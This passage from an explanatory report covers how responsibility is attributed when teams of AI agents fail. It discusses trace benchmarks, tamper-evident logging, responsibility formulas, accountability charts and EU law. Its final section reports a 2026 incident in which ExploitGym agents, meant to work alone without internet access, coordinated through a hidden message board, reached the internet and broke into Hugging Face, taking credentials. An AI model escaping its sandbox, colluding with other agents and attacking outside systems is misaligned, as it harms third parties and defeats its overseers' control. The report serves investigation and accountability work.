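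Five models read every trace in six versions. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

| What the trace contains | Failure detection (F1) | Origin step correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Events and links, with contents redacted | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Metadata, or generic fields from two logging standards | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Structure only | 82.7–100% | 0% |

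The two standards are OpenTelemetry, for software in general, and OpenInference, which extends it to AI applications. Zhu and Pu kept only the fields that map directly onto them, so the result doesn't cover everything a firm could record in those formats. With these fields or the metadata, the models mistook the wrong update, which was a symptom, for the cause at least 97.9% of the time.

Zhu and Pu then hid one kind of information at a time. Hiding the reference that the faulty component had chosen reduced step accuracy to zero for every model. This is partly due to the benchmark's design, because hiding the reference makes the two traces in each pair identical, so no method could get more than half of them right. Hiding provenance (the documents the agents had retrieved and the list that links references to records) lowered step accuracy by between 19 and 80 percentage points.

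Four of the five models did as well or better without tool inputs and state changes. A much smaller record was enough for 86% to 100% accuracy. It contained which agent acted, what it chose, the provenance of that choice and the result of the final check.

If a trace fits two origins equally well, the correct diagnosis is that the origin can't be determined. Zhu and Pu gave models identical traces with different hidden origins and told them to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Claude Opus 5 named a single origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Telling the models to rule out other origins first reduced the rates for the first three to 0%, 13.9% and 38.9%, but made no difference to the other two. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol abstain on more of the cases it could have answered, 34% instead of 24%. A firm that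 gives a judge model a log with too little detail may therefore get a confident accusation that the log doesn't support.

These faults were artificial and nearly all of one type, but redaction also reduced accuracy on 218 natural failures from TraceElephant. The five models identified between 9.6% and 24.3% of the labelled steps from full traces and none from redacted ones. Chen and colleagues also found on this benchmark that fuller records improve attribution.

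### How tamper-evident records work and what they cost

A detailed log is weak evidence if the firm under investigation could have edited it. Tamper-evident logs use a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character changes. Each entry *r*ⱼ gets a fingerprint *h*ⱼ that also covers the previous fingerprint:

*h*ⱼ = *H*(*r*ⱼ, *h*ⱼ₋₁)

If the late-fee firm changed "invoice date" to "due date" in its copy of the planner's message, that entry would no longer match its fingerprint. Recalculating the fingerprint would make the next entry fail to match, and so on to the end of the log. But the firm could recalculate the whole chain, so an outsider needs to hold a copy of a recent fingerprint or control the key that signs the entries.

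Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of records from level 0 (no protection) to level 3 (digital signatures), with append-only storage and hash chains in between. The scale leaves out who holds the signing key, but a firm that holds its own key could rewrite the log and sign it again.

The mechanism adds little delay. Nian and colleagues measured the delay in Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it takes effect. Aegis checks the call against the firm's rules, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person, and writes a signed and chained record. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. These times cover both the check and the record, but not long-term storage or the wait for a person's decision. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in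 a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

Aegis records the agent that made a tool call but only part of the chain of agents and people behind it. If the late-fee planner sent its specification as an ordinary message rather than through a tool, Aegis would not record the step where the error began.

The evidence that existing systems keep poor records is less direct. A code scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. Nian and colleagues argue that projects with such weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, but they didn't examine the records. The number of real flaws may also be well below 617. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings for OpenClaw,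 an open-source AI assistant, and automatic screening dismissed 615 of them as likely false alarms.

Nian and colleagues also tested what an investigator can learn after logs have disappeared, using a method that must be set up beforehand. As each agent writes, the system slightly biases the agent's word choice according to a secret key, and an auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each passage. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a separate test that removed all agent identifiers, it scored 21.5% to 24.5%, while other methods scored at most 4.2%. *Auditable Agents* leaves the scoring details to another paper. If the score is the share of text credited to the right agent, the method did about as well as guessing, which would be right 17% to 25% of the time with four to six agents.

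Even perfect recovery would show only who wrote the words "invoice date". It wouldn't recover the customer's request or show whether the reviewer opened it. Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and acknowledge that they haven't combined them in a complete audit.

They propose that developers publish an Auditability Card, which asks six questions about a system's records. They filled in a sample card for Aegis:

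| Question | Answer for Aegis |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with their inputs, outputs, times and policy decisions |
| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation |
| Which rules can a program check from the record? | Structural rules that the firm configures |
| How much of the chain of responsibility is available? | The immediate caller and session, with only part of the chain above them |
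| What protects the record from changes? | Signatures and a hash chain |
| What happens when logs are missing? | No built-in recovery |

The card would help a customer compare two systems, because it shows what each one leaves out, but it includes no standard for how much is enough. Nian and colleagues define numerical thresholds for an auditable system but give no guidance on where to set them.

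### Metrics in use and metrics still on paper

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on the provenance of agents' outputs and sorted the metrics by maturity. Researchers already measure whether a cited source supports a claim, how often attacks succeed, how often agents break policies, and how well a method locates a failure. But no benchmark in the review measures whether a trace helps anyone fix the failure.

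Four metrics for the trace itself remain proposals. Trace completeness is the share of events that the trace records, and dependency coverage is the share of real dependencies between steps that it captures. Provenance accuracy measures whether the recorded links between events are correct, and temporal consistency measures whether their recorded order makes sense.

Trace completeness sounds like the simplest to define. Let *U* be the events that occurred and *L* the links between them, and let *U*′ and *L*′ be the events and links in the trace. One possible formula is

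completeness = (|*U* ∩ *U*′| + |*L* ∩ *L*′|) / (|*U*| + |*L*|)

If the log of the five-step late-fee run contains all five steps but doesn't record which message led to which, an auditor who counts only steps would score it at 5/5, or 100%. One who also counts the four links between successive steps would score it at 5/9, or 56%. If the reviewer ran ten tests that the log doesn't list, an auditor who counts steps, links and tests would score it at 5/19, or 26%. Each score is correct under its own counting rule. Nian and colleagues' measure of recorded actions would give another figure, because it counts only actions relevant to policy.

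The formula also gives every item equal weight. A log that omitted only the planner's date rule would score well, even though nobody could use it to find the error. The denominator includes events that the log missed, so someone has to know about them from another source. Wang and colleagues suggest test runs in which a second system records everything. That would let a firm evaluate its logging in advance, but not score the log of a real failure.

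Provenance accuracy is harder still to measure, because annotators can reasonably draw different links for the same run. In the late-fee run, one annotator might link the customer's request to the approval, since ignoring it was the reviewer's mistake, while another might leave out a document that the reviewer never read. Wang and colleagues suggest accepting any of several agreed graphs, or weighting each link by how many annotators drew it. They also consider keeping only the links that are necessary to explain the outcome when researchers replay the run, but note that this would discard causes that duplicate each other. In the double bug, for example, either coder's mistake alone would crash the program, so neither link is necessary.

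Dependency coverage is easier to test because researchers can use counterfactual replay, changing a message and rerunning the next step several times per link to see whether the result changes. A program could check temporal consistency from the log alone by counting violations, such as a coder working from a specification after the planner had withdrawn it. But a consistent log can still lack a message that is essential for attribution.

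### Two designs that report attribution results

The strongest attribution result in this area comes from a system without language models. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) reports a mean top-ranked accuracy of 0.97 when 10% of the agents are faulty. The figure comes from 87,480 simulated runs with up to 100 agents, plus some larger tests with 500. The agents were reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. If an answer counts as correct when the top-ranked agent is faulty, guessing would score about 0.10, so the method evidently works well in its own setting.

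The design keeps a tamper-evident log of events and links two events when a statistical test finds that one helps to predict the other. An agent's responsibility for an event *e* depends on the paths through these links from its actions to *e*:

*ρ*ᵢ(*e*) = Σ 0.8^|*p*| over agent *i*'s paths / Σ 0.8^|*p*| over all agents' paths

where |*p*| is the length of a path, so shorter paths count for more. In the late-fee run, suppose the only path to the failure goes from the planner to the coder to the reviewer. The path lengths are 3, 2 and 1, which gives weights of 0.512, 0.64 and 0.8. The planner would get 26% of the responsibility, the coder 33% and the reviewer 41%. The planner gets the smallest share for introducing the error simply because it acted first.

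There are two other reasons to doubt that the 0.97 would carry over to language models. The statistical test needs a long series of measurements, while a team that writes one program may exchange only a handful of messages. The log would also leave out too much, because each 40-byte record holds only fingerprints of what the agent observed and did, along with its reward. That may be enough for a simulated agent with a few possible actions, but a planner's log would lack the words that Zhu and Pu found indispensable.

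In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) tested their design on live language-model pipelines that solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They report that its error in assigning responsibility was about a third of a language-model judge's. They also built a second benchmark, CulpaBench, from the structures of real robot accidents. On CulpaBench, Audita recovered exactly the responsibility they had planted and assigned no blame for genuine accidents, whereas judge models always named someone. The GSM8K result is evidence about language models, though only on tasks with clear right answers. The CulpaBench result mainly shows that the calculation works when the causal structure is known.

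In Audita, every message carries its author's signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on and a statement of its intended effect. At regular intervals, the system seals the messages under one fingerprint, and the vendor, operator, insurer and regulator each hold a copy. If someone later deletes a message, Audita reports a range for each agent's responsibility instead of a single figure.

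The analysis first drops messages whose effects never reached the outcome, such as the planner's wrong folder name. It then calculates Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility for each remaining message, and reruns the task without each proposed cause to check that the risk of failure falls. It reports separately whether an agent had a duty, whether it breached that duty and whether the breach made a difference to the outcome.

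This separation would suit the late-fee case. Correcting any one of the three agents would have prevented the failure, so each would probably have a degree of responsibility of 1. But Audita would classify the coder as a conduit for the planner's error, and it would classify the reviewer as in breach only if the firm had registered a duty to check the customer's request. Du and Chen intend the result as evidence for human and legal judgement, not a replacement for it.

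Their guarantees assume that the run can be repeated exactly, that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. Exact repetition requires fixed models that handle one request at a time, because processing several together changes how numbers are rounded. With a commercial model on a vendor's servers, Audita can offer only statistical support. Shared memory would violate the second assumption unless the system recorded every use of it.

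The list of earlier messages is also a weak point for language models, because it is the agent's own account of what influenced it. Citing a message the agent ignored should do little harm, since the rerun would show no effect. Omitting a message it relied on is a bigger problem, because Audita traces causes backwards through the citations and would presumably never reach that message. A signature proves who wrote the list but doesn't show that the list is accurate, and Wang and colleagues make the same point about protected traces in general.

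### Recording enough without recording everything

Attribution depends most on the contents of messages, which are also what privacy rules most often require a firm to limit. A full late-fee trace would contain customers' names, invoices and payment terms, and perhaps passwords that agents used to reach the accounts. Wang and colleagues observe that minimising a trace conflicts with making it tamper-evident, because a verifier may need the material the firm removed.

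A firm could reduce the conflict by sharing only fingerprints with outsiders and keeping the messages encrypted. In a dispute, an auditor would receive the relevant messages and check them against the fingerprints. The firm should add a secret random value to each message before calculating its fingerprint. Otherwise, an outsider could identify a short text, such as a date, by trying every possibility.

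Zhu and Pu's results suggest that a firm could also record less. In their traces, a decision, its author, its provenance and the result of the final check were nearly always enough for the better models. But each decision in those traces was a single labelled field, whereas a planner's decision to count from the invoice date is a few words in a longer specification, and nobody knows in advance which words will matter. A safer way to save space would be to keep every message in full but store it only once. Agents often receive the whole conversation again at each step, so a log that saves every input separately may hold the same text dozens of times.

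The firm must also decide how long to keep the text, which is harder when failures surface slowly. The late-fee program began overcharging customers a month after it went live. If the firm had deleted message contents after 30 days, it would have lost the planner's specification by the time the first complaint arrived, and the fingerprints would prove only that a specification had existed.

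## The responsibility tensor and other ways to link agents' actions to people

Suppose the late-fee firm kept every message, reran the task many times with a proper review and found that the faulty program almost never shipped. The firm could then correctly identify the reviewer agent's action at step 4 as a cause. But the reviewer can't refund anyone and has no job, licence or money to lose, so someone else has to answer for what it did. The candidates include the company that trained the language model, the vendor that turned it into a reviewer, the firm and its manager.

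### Many hands, responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. The problem is that when many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to identify who is responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and added three obstacles. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, argue that generative AI makes all four problems worse, partly because other companies often modify a model or build on it before it reaches a user.

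In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that it can be unjust to blame a manufacturer or operator for the behaviour of a machine that learns. People normally hold one of them responsible because they can control and predict what the machine does. If the machine learns, neither may be able to predict its behaviour, and then nobody has enough control to deserve the blame. This responsibility gap differs from the problem of many hands, in which many people are to blame but their contributions are hard to separate.

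Whether there is a gap depends partly on how one describes the harm. Nobody at the planner's vendor could have predicted that the planner would confuse these two dates in this specification, but anyone who sells or uses a language model can predict that it will sometimes get a specification wrong. A firm that lets programs ship without a human check has accepted that risk, so there is probably no gap in responsibility for the late fees.

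People can also close a gap by blaming the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish called this a moral crumple zone in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology by putting the blame on the nearest human, who had little control. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left a confused crew to fly the plane. The late-fee firm could create a moral crumple zone by having an employee click "approve" on 200 programs a day. The employee's name would then be on every faulty program, even though they had no real chance to catch the faults.

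### A formula for each party's share

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes calculating how much responsibility each person or company bears. This differs from the 2025 paper that Jinwei Hu also led, which argued for managing responsibility across the whole system.

It starts with a list that links each party to the models, tools and other components it developed, deployed or maintains. The causal contribution of party *p* to a harm *ω* in a run *τ* is

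κ(*p*, *ω*, *τ*) = Pr(*ω* | *τ*) − Pr(*ω* | *τ*₋ₚ)

where *τ*₋ₚ is the same run with *p*'s relevant decisions removed or neutralised. This is the leave-one-out effect, applied to people and companies instead of agents.

The proposal also asks whether a reasonably informed actor in the party's position should have foreseen the harm. This is an objective standard, so a vendor can't escape responsibility by failing to test its product. Each party then gets a share of responsibility, ρ, between 0 and 1, under three conditions:

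- A party's share is proportional to its causal contribution if it should have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise.
- The parties' shares and a residual share for institutions add up to 1.
- A party that contributed to a harm it should have foreseen always gets more than zero.

The institutions are those that could have prevented or absorbed the problem through measures such as standards, certification, monitoring or compensation.

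Three parties to the late-fee failure are the planner's vendor, the reviewer's vendor and the firm. If a different decision by any one of them would have prevented the overcharging, κ = 1 for each. If all three should have foreseen the harm and institutions bear none of the responsibility, each party gets 1/3. If the planner's vendor could not have foreseen it, the other two get 1/2 each.

However, the conditions don't determine the institutions' share. Hu and colleagues define it as whatever remains after the parties have received theirs, but the parties' shares depend on how much goes to the institutions. The conditions are met if the three parties get 1/3 each with nothing for institutions, 1/5 each with 2/5 for institutions, or 1/100 each with 97/100 for institutions.

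The formula also has the same weakness as leave-one-out. If different vendors supplied the two coders in the double bug and there are no other parties, κ = 0 for both vendors, so neither gets any responsibility, however foreseeable the bugs were. The whole share becomes the residual, which Hu and colleagues assign to institutions only if those institutions had the authority and capacity to close the gap; otherwise, nobody is held responsible for the crash.

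### What the tensor adds

The tensor in this proposal is a table of numbers indexed by party, harm and dimension of responsibility. Each entry *R*[*p*, *ω*, *d*] is a score from 0 to 1 for party *p*'s responsibility for harm *ω* on dimension *d*. The eight dimensions are law, morality, standards, regulation, ethics, values, practice and professionalism. Professionalism, for example, concerns which decisions people may legitimately delegate to an agent. Hu and colleagues describe the list as representative rather than complete. Some dimensions, such as law and regulation, are so close that assessors could easily file the same failing under different ones.

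A party's overall share is a weighted sum of its entries:

ρ(*p*, *ω*) = Σ_d *w*_d *R*[*p*, *ω*, *d*]

The weights *w*_d add up to 1 and represent how much each dimension matters in the setting. Here is an invented example with two parties and two dimensions.

| Party | Standards entry | Practice entry | Share if standards weigh 0.75 and practice 0.25 | Share if standards weigh 0.25 and practice 0.75 |
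|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's vendor | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Late-fee firm | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Institutions | – | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Changing the weights reverses the order of the vendor and the firm, although the evidence about the run is the same. The two sets of shares also can't both meet the requirement that shares be proportional to causal contribution, κ, because the formula for κ doesn't include the weights. The paper gives no rule for adjusting the entries when the weights change.

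Hu and colleagues defend the weights on reasonable grounds. People with different values will disagree about responsibility anyway, and written weights let them see where they disagree and argue about it. The companies involved would also have to fix the weights before deployment, in a "responsibility envelope" that records each party's obligations, so a vendor that had agreed to the weights could not demand different ones after a failure. But the company with the most bargaining power could set weights that favour it, and customers would probably have no say.

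Another condition for deployment would require developers to test every combination of components that could be active together. This would be hard to meet because an agent that chooses freely among 20 add-ons has more than a million combinations.

### An incident with no numbers in the tensor

The paper applies the tensor to a web-navigation task from WebArena, a set of simulated websites for testing agents. The abstract describes this example as "a concrete agentic incident", but a failed task harms nobody. The example also involves only one agent.

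A monitoring program reads the agent's steps as they happen and assigns the run so far to one of several states. Each state has a failure risk, estimated from many partial runs. Hu and colleagues link two of these states to parties.

| What the agent did | Failure risk | Party linked to it | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed a poorly chosen search query, such as "CMU" | 0.510 | Developer of the skill, for not specifying what it may retrieve | Standards, practice |
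| Opened a new tab and went to Google | 0.434 | Platform operator, for not restricting navigation | Regulation, professionalism |

A skill is an add-on that gives an agent an ability. The agent's developer also bears some responsibility under standards for deploying the system without testing its components together. The user's entries are negligible, and institutions bear the rest of the responsibility. The state with the highest risk, 0.857, is an early return to the homepage, but the example doesn't link it to any party.

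None of the entries has a number. Hu and colleagues write that the shares can be computed once the parties have set the weights, but the calculation also needs the entries, and the failure risks can't replace them. The figure of 0.510 summarises 643 partial runs, so it doesn't measure what one developer contributed to one failure. It is also a prediction, and a good predictor of failure need not be a cause. For example, one warning state is labelled "explicit error message", and error messages are often symptoms of an earlier mistake. In a second set of tests, which simulated customer service, one warning state covers agents telling customers that insurance isn't allowed, but those agents may simply be following company policy.

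The monitors predicted failures much better than chance on four benchmarks, which could help a firm stop a run before it does damage. Hu and colleagues interpret this as preliminary evidence that systems can estimate causal contributions as they run. To support that claim, they would need to test the suspect decisions with counterfactual replay.

### Whether two assessors would agree

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to make the judgements about foreseeability, authority and obligation that go into the tensor. They do not report testing whether different people would make the same judgements.

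Assessors can disagree at many points. One who saw the agent search for "CMU" might blame the model's developer, because the model chose the query, or the agent's developer, for giving the agent that skill. In the late-fee case, one assessor might describe the harm as "the planner confuses the invoice date with the due date" and consider it unforeseeable, while another might describe it as "a faulty specification leads to overcharging" and consider it obviously foreseeable. Because foreseeability is all or nothing, the vendor's share would be zero under the first description and possibly a third under the second.

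Each party's share also depends on how many parties are listed. If one company supplied both the planner and the coder, it would count once. If two companies supplied them, each with κ = 1, there would be four parties instead of three, and the reviewer's vendor's share would fall from 1/3 to 1/4 even though it had done nothing differently.

Researchers could test this by giving the same traces and contracts to several assessors, who would separately list the parties, judge foreseeability and fill in the entries. Computing Krippendorff's alpha for each task would show where disagreement begins. The assessors would probably disagree a lot, since trained annotators often disagree even about which step was at fault.

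Hu and colleagues note that without any evidence from a run, the tensor reduces to a list of the parties involved. Such a list would already be an improvement for many firms, but there are simpler ways to make one.

### Charts that put a person beside each agent

A RACI chart lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. *Facilitating Trustworthy Human-Agent Collaboration in LLM-based Multi-Agent System oriented Software Engineering* (Ronanki, 2025) adapts it to teams of people and agents. The responsible actor does the work, and the accountable actor delegates the task and checks the result before it is marked complete. Consulted actors give advice, and informed actors only receive updates.

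The most important rule is that an agent may be responsible for a task only if at least one human is accountable for that task. In the late-fee team, the planner could write specifications only if, say, a product manager had to check each one, and that person would have had a chance to notice the wrong date. The chart assigns this forward-looking responsibility before the run.

Ronanki illustrates the method with the planning phase of a software project, using three people and three agents, though one of the agents doesn't exist yet. For example, one agent writes the user stories, short descriptions of what users need, and a business analyst checks them. The paper describes work in progress and has no data on whether the chart improves anything.

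The example also breaks its own rule that every task needs an accountable actor unless the agents have no influence on the result, meaning that they are only informed or not involved. The chart lists two agents as consulted on the product roadmap but marks nobody as accountable. Ronanki explains that the product owner, who does the work, is also the accountable actor. The omission is harmless in a small example, but in a dispute the product owner could point out that the chart had no one assigned to check the agents' advice.

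A completed chart can also set up a moral crumple zone. The chart records that the product manager must check specifications, but not how many arrive each day, how long a proper check takes, or whether the manager can see the customer's original request. A fairer chart would include those details, so that after a failure the firm could tell whether the accountable person had been able to do the job.

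### Duties that a program can check

In *An Accountability-Based Architectural Tactic for Agent Cooperation in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Becattini, Verdecchia and Vicario build the assignment of duties into the software. Each link in their design connects a commissioner, which delegates or supervises work, to the agent responsible for doing it. The link has an "operating scope", which can contain measurable duties such as testing at least 85% of the code.

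When someone adds an agent, the system checks that its type is allowed to have that relationship and that the duties are in the right format. It then stores the relationship, writes an audit record and generates the agent's instructions from the stored duties. A firm could therefore look up which agents had a particular duty at the time of a failure.

The case study added a third agent to a team of two that was building a web application. With the new design, this took 36 lines of configuration and no changes to the program that coordinates the agents. Becattini and colleagues estimate that an ordinary design would need more than 200 lines of code. They got this figure by multiplying the length of their example code by about ten to allow for tests, error handling and other additions. The case study didn't measure whether the records help anyone investigate a failure.

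In the example, an architect agent supervises two developer agents, so both sides of every accountability relationship are language models. Becattini and colleagues adapted an older software pattern for recording responsibilities within organisations and replaced its "parties" with agents. The adapted pattern is useful for coordination, but a customer still can't tell whom to complain to. The design would also need to link the architect agent to a person or company.

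Requiring duties to be measurable also favours duties that are easy to measure. The late-fee coder could have tested 100% of its program using the wrong date in every test, and the audit record would still show that it had fulfilled its duty. Requiring the reviewer to open the customer's request before approving a program would have been more relevant, and just as easy to check from a log of opened files. But opening the request doesn't prove that the reviewer compared it with the program.

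### Five ways for accountability to fail

*LAAF* is broader in scope than either design. It reviews 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents and identifies five dimensions of accountability. The first two columns below summarise each dimension and what happens when it is missing. The last column applies the dimension to the late-fee firm.

| Dimension and its question | Failure when it is missing | How the late-fee firm could fail |
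|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and justification: can people explain their decisions? | Disclosure without consequence | It publishes the trace but answers no questions about it |
| Oversight: can people review and override the system? | Ceremonial sign-off and too much trust in automation | An employee approves 200 programs a day |
| Organisation and governance: are roles and procedures in place? | Aspirations that nobody puts into practice | It promises careful review but assigns no one to do it |
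| Moral and professional: do people keep their duties of care? | People shift responsibility onto the model | It tells customers that "the AI made a mistake" |
| Enforcement and redress: does someone investigate and correct failures? | Accountability in words only | It identifies the planner's error but refunds nobody |

A firm could do well on one of these dimensions and badly on the others, so the table guides an investigation better than a single score would. The review found that researchers gave the least attention to enforcement and redress, the dimension that matters most to someone who has already paid a wrong fee.

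*LAAF* also assigns accountability at four layers. The model's provider answers for what the model is, and the application's developer and the firm using it answer for how they apply the model. The firm and the professional who reviews the output answer for oversight, and the firm answers for governance and redress. According to the review, accountability most often breaks down between the firm and the model's provider. The firm can't give the provider orders, so it has to rely on contracts and regulation or choose another model.

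Each layer has suggested indicators, including how often reviewers override an output and what proportion of incidents the firm closes. These are hard to interpret alone. If reviewers override 1% of outputs, the agents may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading them. The firm could find out which by adding known errors to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. *LAAF* presents its framework as a literature synthesis that nobody has yet validated.

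It also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, but agents that use tools may finish an action before there is anything to review. For such systems, *LAAF* suggests approving actions in advance, limiting how many an agent can take, and making it possible to interrupt and reverse them. It leaves the details to future work.

In 2023, Xia and colleagues drew up a catalogue of accountability metrics from 40 academic studies and 24 other documents. It has 11 process metrics: five for responsibility (such as clear roles and staff training), four for auditability (such as keeping logs) and two for redress. Resource metrics cover the laws, guidelines and tools that support these processes, and product metrics cover what the processes produce, such as contracts, training certificates and audit reports.

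Most of the metrics are yes-or-no questions. The late-fee firm could have earned a "yes" on nearly all of them by writing job descriptions, training its staff, keeping logs and setting up a complaints form, while still charging the wrong fees. Xia and colleagues acknowledged that yes-or-no answers miss much of the complexity and said they were working on validating the metrics with users. The studies that *LAAF* reviewed, which run to March 2026, still shared no metrics for accountability and included few tests of whether oversight catches harmful outputs, so the catalogue has evidently not become a common standard, even if someone has validated it since 2023.

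### What the EU AI Act assigns by role

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role, without a responsibility tensor, and gives most of them to the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while the deployer uses it. A firm that builds a multi-agent system for its own use can be both.

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which must record events automatically. The provider and deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If these rules applied to the late-fee firm, it could not delete those logs after 30 days. But the duty to record events doesn't clearly require the full text of every message between agents, which is often needed for attribution.

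The provider must also design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This gives an overseer some protection from becoming a crumple zone, because a firm that assigns oversight to an untrained employee is itself in breach. However, *LAAF* finds that the literature rarely specifies what a human overseer should review, when, or with what information.

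These duties don't apply yet, although *LAAF* treats them as already in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, a date that the Slovenian regulator AKOS also gives in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For high-risk systems built into products such as machinery, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

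The late-fee system would probably not count as high-risk even then. The Act's list of stand-alone systems covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not ordinary invoicing. One task in Ronanki's example might qualify, because the list includes systems that allocate work to employees based on their behaviour or personal traits.

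Missing logs or an overseer without authority would be enough for a regulator to establish a breach of these duties, without showing which agent caused a harm or that any harm occurred. *LAAF* gives the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A fine wouldn't compensate the customers, so they would need another law for that.

### What compensation leaves to proof

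The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. The manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not at fault, and the maker of a defective component can be liable too.

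An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A company with poor records may therefore be in a weaker position than one with a full trace.

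If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them. The companies then have to divide the amount among themselves, and causal shares such as Shapley values might help them do so. Hu and colleagues argue that a different legal rule, the presumption of fault in the proposed AI Liability Directive, could not handle harm from interacting components. The European Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025.

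The directive wouldn't help the late-fee customers, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not money lost to a wrong invoice. Their simplest claim would be under their contracts with the firm, which charged them fees they didn't owe.

| Legal route | Who has the duty | What the regulator or claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Provider and deployer, each for its own role | A breach, with no need to show harm |
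| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer of the product or defective component | Defect, damage and causal link, sometimes with the help of a presumption |
| Customer's contract | The firm that charged the fee | That the contract didn't allow the fee |

The customers wouldn't have to know that the firm used agents, let alone which one made the mistake. The firm would need that information if it tried to recover its losses from the reviewer's vendor. It would have to show that the reviewer didn't work as the vendor had promised, and that a reviewer that did would have stopped the program. Counterfactual replay could provide evidence for the second point. But if the vendor had promised only that the reviewer would test programs against their specifications, the reviewer would have worked as promised, and the firm would have to bear the loss or pursue the planner's vendor instead.

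## The Hugging Face incident, in which investigators had to account for about 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It then had to work out which of tens of thousands of agents had taken part, whereas the late-fee firm knows which three agents worked on its program.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. An agent proves success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. From 8 July, many exchanged messages and reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers.

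Three outside researchers investigated the incident, working for METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own technical report.

### Finding out whose agents they were

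Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI writes that it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected its data.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside platform, and warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

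Investigators identified the organisation behind the intrusion nine days after it began. The decisive evidence was a match between two companies' records. The server name alone would have been ambiguous, because an outsider who had broken into OpenAI could have left the same clue.

OpenAI's August report added other affected parties. The agents had used an account belonging to a customer of a storage platform, which the report calls only "Organization 1". They had also taken over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI presents these as further findings rather than a correction to its July announcement.

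### How the investigators arrived at 1,200 and 700

The agents left their messages on an improvised message board on an internal OpenAI server. Wijk and colleagues received 1.2 million entries from it, most of them fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Counting each file once, they found 5,161 files and about 70,000 other messages for 7 to 13 July. A second count, based on the agents' transcripts, gave about 110,000 messages. The investigators think this is too high, partly because it includes messages that agents tried to post but couldn't.

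The transcripts are the agents' execution traces, including the reasoning they wrote before acting. OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts for the board's name and found it in 1,196, which matches the published figure of about 1,200 agents. Of these, 1,074 came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The search would also have picked up agents that read the board without writing on it. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in total, including an earlier selection that partly overlapped with this one.

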